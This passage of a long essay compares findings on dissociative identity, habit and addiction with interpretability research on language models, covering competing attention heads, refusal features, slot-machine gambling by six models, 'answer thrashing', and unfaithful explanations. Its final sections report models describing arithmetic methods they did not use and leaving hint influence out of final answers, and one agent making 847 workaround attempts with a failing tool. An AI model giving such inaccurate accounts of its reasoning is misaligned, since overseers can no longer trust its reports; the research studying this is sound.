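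The scans are also weak evidence. The studies by Vissia's and Strouza's teams come from the same Dutch project, so they may share many patients. Both reported some results at a threshold of p < 0.005 without correcting for the number of places tested. If a scan covered 50,000 independent points, about 250 would pass that threshold by chance. The researchers counted only clusters of adjacent points, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Functional Neuroimaging in Dissociative Disorders*, Modesti, Rapisarda and colleagues (2022) found 13 usable studies, with only 51 DID patients in total, and described earlier findings as sometimes conflicting.

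Expectations could also produce differences between identities. Vissia's team required a trauma-related identity that could recall traumatic memories and tended to become highly aroused by threatening cues, and a neutral identity that tried to avoid those memories. A patient who sincerely did what each role required would probably show different brain activity in each, as anyone might when dwelling on a painful memory and then trying to put it out of mind.

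### One memory with different access

Suppose a woman with DID hides a spare key under a flowerpot while in one identity, then switches to another and needs to get into the house. If the identities had separate memory stores, she would be no more likely than a stranger to look under the flowerpot. If they share one memory, she could still be more likely to look there, even if she sincerely says she doesn't know where the key is. She might not try to remember, or she might think of the flowerpot but feel that the memory is someone else's.

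The experiments favour the view that the identities share one memory but differ in what the patient searches for, reports and regards as her own. Patients may still have real trouble retrieving some memories, but that doesn't mean the memories are missing. A change in how someone describes herself doesn't show that a different agent has taken over, and neither does a change of persona in a language model.

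The evidence therefore supports only the mildest grade of division, in which signals compete within one agent. A wish to remember can conflict with a strong urge to avoid distress, and the balance can change with the patient's state. A sudden switch in behavior doesn't require a second agent, since a hungry and thirsty mouse can pursue food for a long stretch and then abruptly switch to water. No experiment described here has found a double dissociation between identities, which would be evidence for separate controllers. Nor has any shown one identity using private information to find a new route to a goal that another identity opposes.

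Based on the memory experiments, Roepke and colleagues advise therapists to take the patient's experience seriously but to correct the belief that no memories pass between identities. They also advise against encouraging the patient to develop the identities further.

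## Do transformers contain mechanisms that compete?

The experiments on dissociative identity disorder suggest that signals compete within one agent, but nobody could observe those signals directly. In a transformer, researchers can measure what each component adds to the residual stream, alter it, and see how the model's output changes.

### How many contributions produce one word

Suppose a user gives a language model the text "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". One mechanism, which retrieves facts stored during training, adds 4 to the score of "Paris". Another, which copies from the prompt, adds 5 to the score of "Rome". If no other token matters, the probability of Rome is:

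e⁵/(e⁴ + e⁵) ≈ 0.73

Only the difference between the scores counts, so a lead of 1 always gives 73%, and a lead of 3 would give 95%.

The basal ganglia release one action and keep blocking the others, but nothing blocks Paris here. It keeps its score of 4, and a program that draws tokens according to their probabilities will write it about 27% of the time. The output is still a whole word because the program draws just one token.

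Treating the vector as a plain sum of the components' outputs is a slight simplification. A late component can respond to the output of earlier ones and cancel it. McCormick (2025) also points out that the normalisation steps between components transform the whole vector instead of adding to it, though their effect seems minor.

### A remembered fact against the prompt

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this kind of conflict in GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of 10,000 prompts, the model scored the false word higher than the true one.

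Two heads in the last two layers provided most of the opposition to the false word. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the score of "Apple". When the researchers disabled the two heads, the share of true answers fell from about 4% to under 1%. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, changing only two of the model's 33,264 attention values, the share rose to 50%.

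Lowering a wrong answer is not the same as raising the right one. Suppose "Madrid" also has a score of 3 in the example about France:

| | Paris | Rome | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores (4, 5 and 3) | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| After taking 3 off Rome | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| After adding 3 to Paris | 87% | 12% | 2% |

Subtracting 3 from Rome's score makes Madrid more likely as well as Paris. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* when they repeated the experiment with the second sentence rewritten as a question. Strengthening the two heads cut the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175, but the number of true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751, and the model answered more than 1,300 prompts with some other word.

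GPT-2 therefore learned a form of suppression that its designers did not build in. But the two heads suppress copying, and do not select among actions in general the way the basal ganglia may.

Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 and in the larger Pythia 6.9B. But in Llama 3.1 8B they found much less specialisation, and changing the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. In GPT-2, wording the prompt as a question instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of true answers from about 5% to 50%, without any change to the heads.

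### The same conflict in newer models

Researchers came to call the two kinds of component "memory heads" and "context heads", which implies that each head always belongs to one side. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that many heads switch sides depending on the prompt. In one of Google's small Gemma models, disabling one head raised the probability of the prompt's false answer by 0.13 when the prompt stated the falsehood in a single sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when the prompt made the same claim in a coherent paragraph. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

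The effects of disabling several heads were not additive either. With the coherent paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads use the output of earlier ones, so disabling one head changes what others do.

The heads still causally affect the outcome. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) examined Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *Rewired or Gated?*, before and after instruction tuning, the later training that makes a text predictor follow requests. They correctly predicted in all 36 cases whether strengthening or weakening a group of heads would make a model follow the prompt more or less. The untuned Gemma model followed a one-sentence falsehood 87% of the time. Disabling five specific heads lowered that figure by 83 percentage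 points, while disabling five random heads in the late layers made almost no difference.

Instruction tuning made the models harder to mislead with a single sentence. The untuned models followed the misleading sentence 65 to 87% of the time, and the tuned ones 22 to 37%. But a coherent false passage misled both kinds at least 88% of the time.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models and found that later training had no consistent effect on whether they answered from memory or from the prompt. Later training made Qwen3 models give the remembered answer less often, by 13 percentage points on average, and Ministral-3 Instruct models more often, by 21. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and prompt is not a stable property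 of a model.

Some false answers do not result from a conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues asked some small models who had written a book, after a prompt that named the wrong author. The models repeated the false name, but they also could not name the right author without the false statement in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a study in which adding any passage to the prompt, even an irrelevant one that offered no rival answer, displaced a correct remembered answer in over 60% of cases.

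### Declining to answer by default

The best-known example of one mechanism holding back another comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model had not learned about anyone notable by that name in training. It completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when it answered as the assistant, it apologised and said that it could find no record of him.

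Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to features that are active when the assistant says it lacks information. These "can't answer" features seem to come on by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation with an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Other features respond to the mention of sport and promote the name of a sport, but in this case the apology received more support.

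If the question is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate others that indicate a known name or a known answer. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model writes "Basketball". This procedure resembles that of the basal ganglia, where a default block also stays in place until another signal lifts it. But the circuit in Claude controls only whether to attempt an answer, whereas the basal ganglia may help to choose among everything an animal could do.

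The circuit fails when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. The known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

Partial recognition can be enough to make a model guess instead of apologizing. To use invented numbers, suppose the default adds 6 to the score of an apology, while the model's best guess has a score of 4. A very familiar name takes 5 off the apology's score, which leaves it at 1, well below the guess. A less familiar name might take off only 2.5, which leaves the apology at 3.5. The model would still guess 62% of the time, even if it had no relevant fact stored.

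Other models have similar features. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that distinguish known from unknown players, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline to answer almost every question, and could make it decline to answer one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who does not exist.

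But not every model declines by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer unless something in the question triggers a refusal. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, and it still gave wrong answers to most such questions. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions of this kind that it could not answer correctly. Kazei thinks later training determines which response is the default.

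### Testing whether a feature causes anything

A feature can be active whenever a model behaves a certain way without helping to cause that behavior. Kazei found one feature that was active in 97% of refusals and seemed to represent apologies, but strengthening it never made the model begin with "Sorry" or anything similar. The model usually began refusals with the word "As" ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). Strengthening a different feature, which corresponded to that word, produced a refusal-style opening for all 30 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly.

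To strengthen a feature, researchers add a multiple of its direction to the residual stream:

new state = old state + α × feature direction

Here α sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative α weakens the feature. Any large enough change can disrupt a model, so researchers compare the effect with that of changes of the same size in random directions. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, used this kind of intervention and found that features predicted the model's response far better than they controlled it.

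Swapping one feature for another is a more specific test. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly says that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Texas were active while it produced this answer. When they inhibited those features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A general disruption would be very unlikely to produce that answer.

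The tracing method has serious limits. *Circuit Tracing* explains that researchers train a more readable replacement for part of the model, then trace the steps in the replacement. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. That selection is central to the conflicts between memory and prompt.

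Some of the researchers' interventions on the known-name circuit did not work as expected. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Other effects appeared only when the researchers pushed features far beyond their normal levels. They think they have found only part of the mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a further problem, using a small artificial model whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The type of replacement Anthropic used can turn a chain of steps into several direct contributions that add up to the same answer. For example, a trace might show Dallas promoting Austin directly when the model identified Texas first. The method could therefore make a model look more like a set of competing signals than it is. The evidence that this happens in real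 language models is still preliminary.

### Is any of this a drive?

The "can't answer" features push behaviour toward one kind of outcome, as a drive does, but that isn't enough to make them drives, because any feature that promotes a word does the same. Thirst also builds up while an animal goes without water, falls when it drinks, and can make it walk, lick or press a lever. The "can't answer" features depend on the text in the model's context, and nothing builds up when the model goes a long time without declining a question.

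A drive should also keep pushing toward its outcome after the first step. When Kazei pushed Qwen toward refusing, every answer began in the style of a refusal, but only about 30% were actual refusals. In most of the others, the model went on to answer the question. Kazei applied the push only once, before the first word, so a feature that stayed active might have had a more lasting effect.

Claude's plans for rhymes look more like goals. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues could change the line's last word by replacing these features at the line break, but the same change at any other point had no effect. They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

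These features influence both the last word of the line and the words leading up to it. Two possible endings are active at once, so this is also competition. But the plan lasts for one line, and writing that line doesn't require separate agents for "rabbit" and "habit".

### Could there be separate controllers?

Copying from the prompt and recalling learned facts loosely count as competing mechanisms, because each can produce an answer without the other. A model can copy an author's name from the prompt even if it never learned who wrote the book, and it can recall a country's capital when the prompt doesn't contain it.

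Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found something like a double dissociation in a small Qwen model. They identified the eight attention heads that mattered most when the prompt contradicted a remembered fact, and the eight that mattered most for recalling facts. The two sets did not overlap. Removing the first set reversed the model's preference between the two answers in 84% of conflicts, but in fewer than 1% of recall questions. Removing the second set harmed the model's performance much more on recall questions than on conflicts.

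This is good evidence for specialised circuits, but weaker evidence for separate controllers than the double dissociation in rats. The rats' two brain areas supported different ways of controlling the same lever press, whereas Gupta and Gupta's heads support different tasks. One set of heads could supply a fact and the other could determine whether the model uses it, as successive steps in a single decision.

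Training a transformer on one objective does not rule out separate controllers, because two controllers can share the same goal. The planner and the store of habits in Daw, Niv and Dayan's model did, and GPT-2 learned both to copy and to suppress copying from a single objective. The single objective is still a common argument against separate controllers, and it does leave little room for a part with its own goals. If the next word in the training text is "Paris", the training algorithm weakens whatever made "Rome" more likely and strengthens whatever made "Paris" more likely, wherever it is in the network.

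The argument that the weights stay fixed while people use the model also doesn't rule out a division. Fixed weights only limit how a division could grow. One that already existed would remain, just as a rat that stopped learning would still have both of its controllers.

The lack of separate teaching signals seems more important. In Greenstreet and colleagues' mice, a dopamine signal strengthened repeated actions regardless of reward. A transformer normally has no such signal, so no part of it keeps learning from repetition alone. If copying starts to produce errors during training, those errors weaken copying and strengthen whatever would have given the right answer.

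The best argument for separate controllers is that companies train models in stages with different objectives. Pretraining favours a plausible guess, such as pickleball, while later training favours admitting ignorance. Each stage could in principle leave its own mechanism, and the two could conflict.

The evidence so far suggests that later training mostly adjusts mechanisms that already exist. Gupta and Gupta trained one model in nine different ways. In every version whose heads they tested, at least seven of the eight most important heads for conflicts were the same as before. One method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, raised how often the model followed the prompt from 59% to 96% on one test. On another test, adding a direction they had found before any of this training produced 35% of that method's gain. Pandere and colleagues also found mostly the same heads at work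 before and after instruction tuning. Ferrando and colleagues found their name features in Gemma before its chat training, and the same features controlled refusals afterwards.

These studies used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and Gupta and Gupta's starting model was already instruction-tuned. Their reinforcement learning runs lasted only 200 steps. Much longer training on a very different objective might build something new.

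The text a model has already written can also give one mechanism a lasting advantage. Kazei forced Qwen to begin its answers with the usual opening of a refusal, without changing anything inside the model, and got about as many refusals as by altering its internal state. A brief lead for one mechanism can affect everything that follows, much as a mouse that has started drinking tends to go on drinking. The advantage isn't always permanent, since in answer thrashing a model keeps switching between two answers as it writes. Both mechanisms have access to the text, so it gives neither any private information.

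A better test for separate controllers would resemble outcome devaluation. Researchers could train a model until it reliably chose one command, then state in the prompt that the command now deletes files. Removing one set of attention heads might make the model ignore the warning, while removing another might make it lose its trained preference and depend entirely on what the prompt says about outcomes. If both happened, the two sets would control the same choice in different ways.

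## Do language models behave addictively or compulsively?

Experimenters test whether a rat is acting from habit by giving it a reason to stop pressing a lever and watching whether it stops. Language models also sometimes carry on when they have a reason to stop. Some have played a losing slot machine until their money ran out, which looks like addiction. Others have worked out the right answer to a problem and then kept writing a different one, which looks like a compulsion. Either resemblance could be superficial, depending on what causes the behavior.

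### Six models at a losing slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100. The machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time and nothing otherwise, so every dollar bet lost ten cents on average. Before each round, the model could bet or stop and keep the money it had left. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its own bet, from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule, using 32 versions of the prompt.

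| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt when choosing the bet | Average rounds when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 |

Part of the difference is arithmetic. A player who always bets $10 can go broke in the first ten rounds only by losing all ten, which happens about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). With $20 bets, losing the first five rounds is enough, and that happens about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

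Gamblers who chase losses raise their bets to win back what they have lost. To test models for this, Lee and colleagues measured what share of its balance a model bet before and after a loss. They recorded the percentage increase, counting any decrease as zero. For example, a model that loses $10 out of $100 and then bets $15 of the remaining $90 has raised its bet from 10% of its balance to 16.7%, an increase of 67%. If it bets $10 again, the share still rises by 11% because the balance has shrunk. After a single loss, the share rose by 58% when models chose their bets and by 10% when they could not. It also rose by 28% after a win, so the models were not only chasing losses.

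When models chose their bets, the share of rounds in which they bet at least half of their balance rose from almost zero to about 20%. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies came from a single large first bet, before there was any loss to chase.

### The freedom to bet again

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of letting a model choose its bets separately from the effect of bet size. They ran three of the models under two rules with the same maximum bet. The model either had to bet the maximum every time or could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over the three models, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the model could choose, even though it bet less per round. These games used a prompt with five added instructions and hints. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt under either rule.

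A further experiment on Llama added one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after a first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps to it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

Llama went broke under the third rule because it kept playing, not because it made larger bets. Its average bet was $31 under that rule, compared with $68 under the first. Almost anyone who never stops playing a losing machine will eventually run out of money.

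The comparison is slightly biased against the third rule. A player who loses $70 has $30 left, and under the first rule the next bet takes all of it, so this is an obvious point to stop. But that can't fully explain the stopping, because when Llama picked one bet and kept to it, it bet about $37 on average. A first loss then left enough for another round, and Llama still stopped more often than not.

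### Setting a target

In a second game, the models could leave or choose among three investments. All three lost 10% on average, but they ranged from a 50% chance of getting back 1.8 times the stake to a 10% chance of getting back nine times the stake. When the prompt told the models to set their own target, bankruptcy rose from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference. The models with a target chose the riskiest investment more often, and in almost half the games they raised the target as they played.

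The average hides large differences. GPT-4o-mini went from 16% to 50%, while Gemma went from 10.6% to 10.9%.

Choosing a riskier investment is a sensible response to having a target. Suppose a player with $100 needs $180. If it can stake everything on the 50% investment, it has a 50% chance of reaching the target. If it bets $10 at a time, its chance is only about one in eight, because the small average loss on each bet adds up. So the models may have made riskier choices because the prompt gave them a new goal, not because they lost control. Raising the target during play is harder to explain this way, and closer to what gamblers do.

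### Poor calculation or imitation?

The models may not have realised that they should stop. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that included both the win rate and the payout had bankruptcy rates only about 5 to 8 percentage points lower. But a model given both facts still has to multiply them and conclude that it should stop.

Lee and colleagues then added an instruction saying that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When the models could choose their bets, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% in Gemini, from 15% to 0% in Gemma and from 82% to 47% in Llama. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this experiment, with or without the instruction. So a failure to draw the right conclusion on their own explains most of the bankruptcies in Gemini and Gemma. Llama is the only one of the five that still often went bankrupt despite the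 instruction, and it is also one of the smallest.

The other rival explanation is that the models were imitating people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, down to $66, wrote that it wanted to gain $34 to get back to at least $100. A human gambler might well say the same, and pretraining data includes a lot of text about gamblers. When the models could choose their bets, five of the six used more language about recovering losses.

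Lee and colleagues tested imitation by adding an example game to the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or kept raising the bets. Among the commercial models, the example with rising bets increased bankruptcy in only one of six comparisons, from 21% to 52% in Gemini. They concluded that imitation explains little of the effect. However, the experiment tested only whether models copy an example in the prompt. It could not rule out that a model told it is "at a casino", and given a running count of its consecutive losses, continues the way gambling stories usually do. In the investment game, which does not mention a casino, letting the models choose the amount mostly made the games longer and did not sharply increase bankruptcy. That fits the idea that the models imitate gambling stories, although the two games differ in other ways. Researchers could keep the slot machine's exact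 odds but describe the task as something unrelated to gambling, such as a series of repairs, and see whether the models still try again after every loss.

### Predicting and changing the bets from inside

In Llama and Gemma, the researchers also recorded internal activity just before each decision. They used it to predict what share of its balance the model would bet, after removing the variation that the balance and the number of rounds could explain. In the slot machine game, a set of 200 features explained about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma and 11% in Llama. A rule fitted to one game did not work on another. Pushing the model's internal activity along the direction that predicted the bets did not change them. Similarly, the apology feature in Qwen appeared in nearly every refusal but did not cause any.

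Lee and colleagues found a different direction that did change the bets. They averaged each model's internal state over the boldest quarter of bets, allowing for the balance and the round, and subtracted the average over the most cautious quarter. Adding this direction across six layers made both models bet more than adding random directions of the same size did. Removing it cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. In Gemma, the effect was somewhat stronger after a loss than after a win.

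This is good causal evidence that something inside the models affects how much they bet, but it isn't evidence of a craving. A model that bets more in some rounds than in others must differ internally between those rounds, and the same method would probably find a direction for writing longer sentences. A more general urge to take risks should carry over from one game to another. The researchers predicted how Gemma would respond in ten cross-game combinations. They needed eight correct predictions to pass and got seven. All three failures involved a game in which Gemma already bet in 82% of rounds, leaving little room for it to bet more often.

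### What is missing from the addiction

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, and do not claim that the models experience craving or withdrawal. The models also seem to mostly lack the mechanism behind human addiction.

In the incentive-sensitization theory, repeated drug use changes the brain for months or years. Playing the slot machine did not change the models' weights, and every game began with an empty history, so earlier bankruptcies could not affect later games. Llama did bet a larger share of its balance as a game went on, but only the record of the game in its prompt carried over from one round to the next.

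A cue such as a lighter or a street corner triggers craving in a person with an addiction because it has repeatedly come before the drug. When four of the models chose their own bets, their bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with no additions to the prompt to 59% with all five. But these additions were instructions and information, such as "set a target", which the models already understood from training. They did not gain their influence by coming before wins. A better test of "wanting" would pair a meaningless word with wins on one machine, then show the word beside another machine where it predicts nothing.

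A test for "wanting" must also separate it from liking. Lip-licking can indicate that a rat likes a taste, but the gambling experiments had no similar sign of whether a model liked winning, so they could not show that it pursued wins more than it liked them.

The models are also old and mostly small. All six date from 2024 or 2025, and the two whose internals the researchers examined have 8 and 9 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues leave frontier-scale models to future work. With some prompts the GPT models never went bankrupt, so today's much more capable models may not gamble as Llama did.

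### A prediction error inside a language model

One mechanism involved in addiction has a counterpart in a language model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, found a signal resembling the reward prediction error in Llama 3 70B, even though it was pretrained only to predict text.

The model played a simple version of the two-step task for 30 rounds in each of 100 runs, with its earlier choices and rewards in the prompt. In each round, it chose left or right, which took it to one of two places, then chose left or right again and got a reward. It did clearly better than chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did not learn. A program that learns from prediction errors matched the model's choices better than one that used only immediate reward, and far better than one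 that just repeated earlier choices. But in this version of the task, a given choice always led to the same place, so a planner would have behaved in much the same way.

Inside the model, the activity of one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the program's prediction error, rising and falling when a reward or a destination was unexpected. When the researchers switched off this feature, the model did significantly worse and its choices looked less like the learning program's. Switching off a feature unrelated to the error did not make the choices look less like the program's. Pushing the error feature far down also weakened the match between the model's later activity and the values of the available actions, as expected if the model uses the error to work out those values.

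So Llama seems to follow part of the same procedure as a brain learning from reward, and the feature plays a similar causal role within the game. Demircan and colleagues also found similar signals when the model learned, without any reward, which places in a connected set followed which. This is another resemblance to dopamine.

The important difference from addiction is where the learning is stored. A dopamine burst changes connections in the brain, and the change outlasts the burst. In Llama, the error affects the model's activity while it reads the game but does not change its weights.

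In Redish's theory, addiction also needs a prediction error that learning can't cancel, and an ordinary reward in a prompt doesn't produce one. Researchers could create one by holding the error feature at a high level whenever the model picked a certain option. If the feature works like the prediction error in Redish's equation, the model should value that option more and more as the game goes on. Even then, it would lose the preference once the game was no longer in its prompt.

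### Working out 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a stranger kind of persistence called "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. In one training example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly calculated 24 but wrote 48. It identified the mistake and tried many times to correct it, but kept writing 48. It wrote in capital letters that its fingers were possessed, derived 24 once more and gave 48 as its final answer.

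The cause was apparently an error in the training data. The answer key for this problem listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48, and the model had memorised that answer even though it calculated a different one. When researchers traced the final "48" back through the model, they found a feature that promoted writing 48 and was already active while the model was processing the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, and its output mentioned a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48.

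The competition between scores described earlier could explain so many failures in a row. Suppose the memorised answer gives 48 a lead of 3 over 24 whenever the model is about to state the area. The model will then write 48 about 95% of the time and occasionally write 24. If each attempt is independent, it will fail six times in a row in about three cases out of four. But the attempts may not be independent, because every 48 the model writes becomes part of the text it can copy from.

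Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview broadened the explanation. Thrashing also happened with things like variable names in code, where no answer key was involved, and Anthropic now thinks that memorising any sequence can cause it. It occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered and gave the right answer, but sometimes it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

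Both cards report internal activity related to emotion. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also in many long stretches of reasoning that showed no distress. Anthropic averaged 40 examples from Mythos Preview and found that activity representing stubbornness and outrage jumped when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and then returned to normal. Since the jump came with the first mistake, it is more likely to be a response to the mistake than its cause. The activity might still affect how long the struggle lasts.

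### Later models and similar failures

Anthropic did not see answer thrashing when people tried out Opus 4.6 in ordinary use, and expected it to be very rare outside training. But the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes something similar in models already in use. Anthropic wanted to prevent people from using the model to develop competing AI systems. Early prototypes of a safeguard altered the model's abilities while it was running, which caused repeated reasoning failures that resembled answer thrashing. The version Anthropic launched did not increase signs of distress, and Anthropic later replaced it with one that passes such requests to a less capable model.

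These failures suggest that a faulty memory is only one way to produce the behaviour. Anything that keeps pushing the output away from what the model has worked out might also produce it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) has no section on answer thrashing and describes the emotional tone of the model's training transcripts as neutral to mildly positive, but neither shows that thrashing has stopped.

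A model's answer can also contradict its reasoning with no visible sign of conflict. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen3-32B, under pressure to change its answer, reasoned to the correct option and then gave a different one. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most likely next token immediately after the reasoning. Its average probability was 0.82, so if the program sampled tokens instead of always choosing the most likely one, some of the wrong answers might have been unlucky draws, but the others need another explanation.

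*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses the similar term "cognitive thrashing" for a different problem. Some models given scrambled maths problems wrote at enormous length without making progress. One produced an average of 27,000 tokens on one kind of puzzle and solved none of them. These models had no correct answer for anything to override.

### Compulsion, tic or slip?

Thrashing differs from a tic, although the model's complaint about its possessed fingers makes it sound like one, or like the alien hand of some neurological patients. The model writes 48 in response to a particular problem, while a tic can occur almost anywhere. Thrashing also starts with training that made one answer too strong, and there is no sign of the general failure of suppression that may cause tics.

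A compulsion is a closer match in some ways. Like the woman at the sink, the model repeats an act even though its output expresses a wish to stop. Another wash may calm her for a while, but writing 48 does not seem to have any calming effect. In Mythos Preview, activity representing calm and contentment fell at the first wrong answer and stayed low until the thrashing ended.

Another episode in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview looks compulsive in a different way, but it is persistence in a task. The model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, and the tool returned nothing. The model made 847 attempts, while activity representing desperation built up. Someone with OCD may repeat a ritual in a fixed order, but the model kept trying new ways to reach the same goal, such as putting the output into file names. Its training to finish what it starts is probably enough to explain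 this behavior.

The closest human match for the triangle problem is a slip of habit, like driving to the old office after starting a new job. Both have the same cause, at least in outline: learning ties a response to a situation, which then triggers the response even when it is wrong. Reward strengthened the answer "48" during training, and the problem triggered that answer even though the model had worked out the right one. The habit theory of OCD proposes that compulsions arise the same way, but the evidence in patients is mixed. In the model, by contrast, researchers found both the faulty reward and a feature that carried its effect.

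The model's behavior still only partly resembles a human habit. Robert Hardwick's participants stopped pressing the old keys when they had slightly more time to prepare, and a driver who notices a wrong turning can usually go the right way next time. The model repeatedly flagged its mistake but kept making it, because its corrections had to pass through the same step that kept producing 48.

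## Do language models show anything like a split brain or dissociated identities?

The model that kept writing 48 flagged its mistake, but language models can also give fluent, false accounts of their own workings without any sign of an error. The split-brain patient P.S. did something similar when he explained his choice of a snow shovel by mentioning a dirty chicken shed. Copies of one model can also have different information, like the hemispheres after callosotomy, and a model can turn from a helpful character into a malicious one, which looks like a switch between identity states.

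### How Claude adds 36 and 59

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model," which traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features, also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked out that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. But when asked how it got there, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

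The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe carrying. It learned its own way of adding because that way produced correct answers. Neither process ensures that the explanation matches the calculation.

P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had no access to the snowy scene because surgeons had cut the connection between his hemispheres, but no connection has been cut in Claude. While a transformer writes an explanation, its attention heads can read the internal activity at earlier positions in the text, including the activity that produced the sum. Each layer can read only what the layers below it computed there, but much of the relevant information is still available. The shoppers who denied that the stockings' placement had affected their choice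 are a closer match than P.S., because their brains were intact.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they have more room to say what influenced them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 such models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In these runs, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Young extended, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

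Small differences between models mean little here, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same runs in three ways.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the influence in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. That may be too strong, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But the models could read their reasoning when they wrote their answers, so unlike P.S., they had a record of what had influenced them.

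Young also describes a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A missing connection should hide both kinds equally. What the model has learned to mention seems to explain the difference better. This also fits Young's finding that a model's family and training were better predictors of how often it acknowledged hints than its size was.

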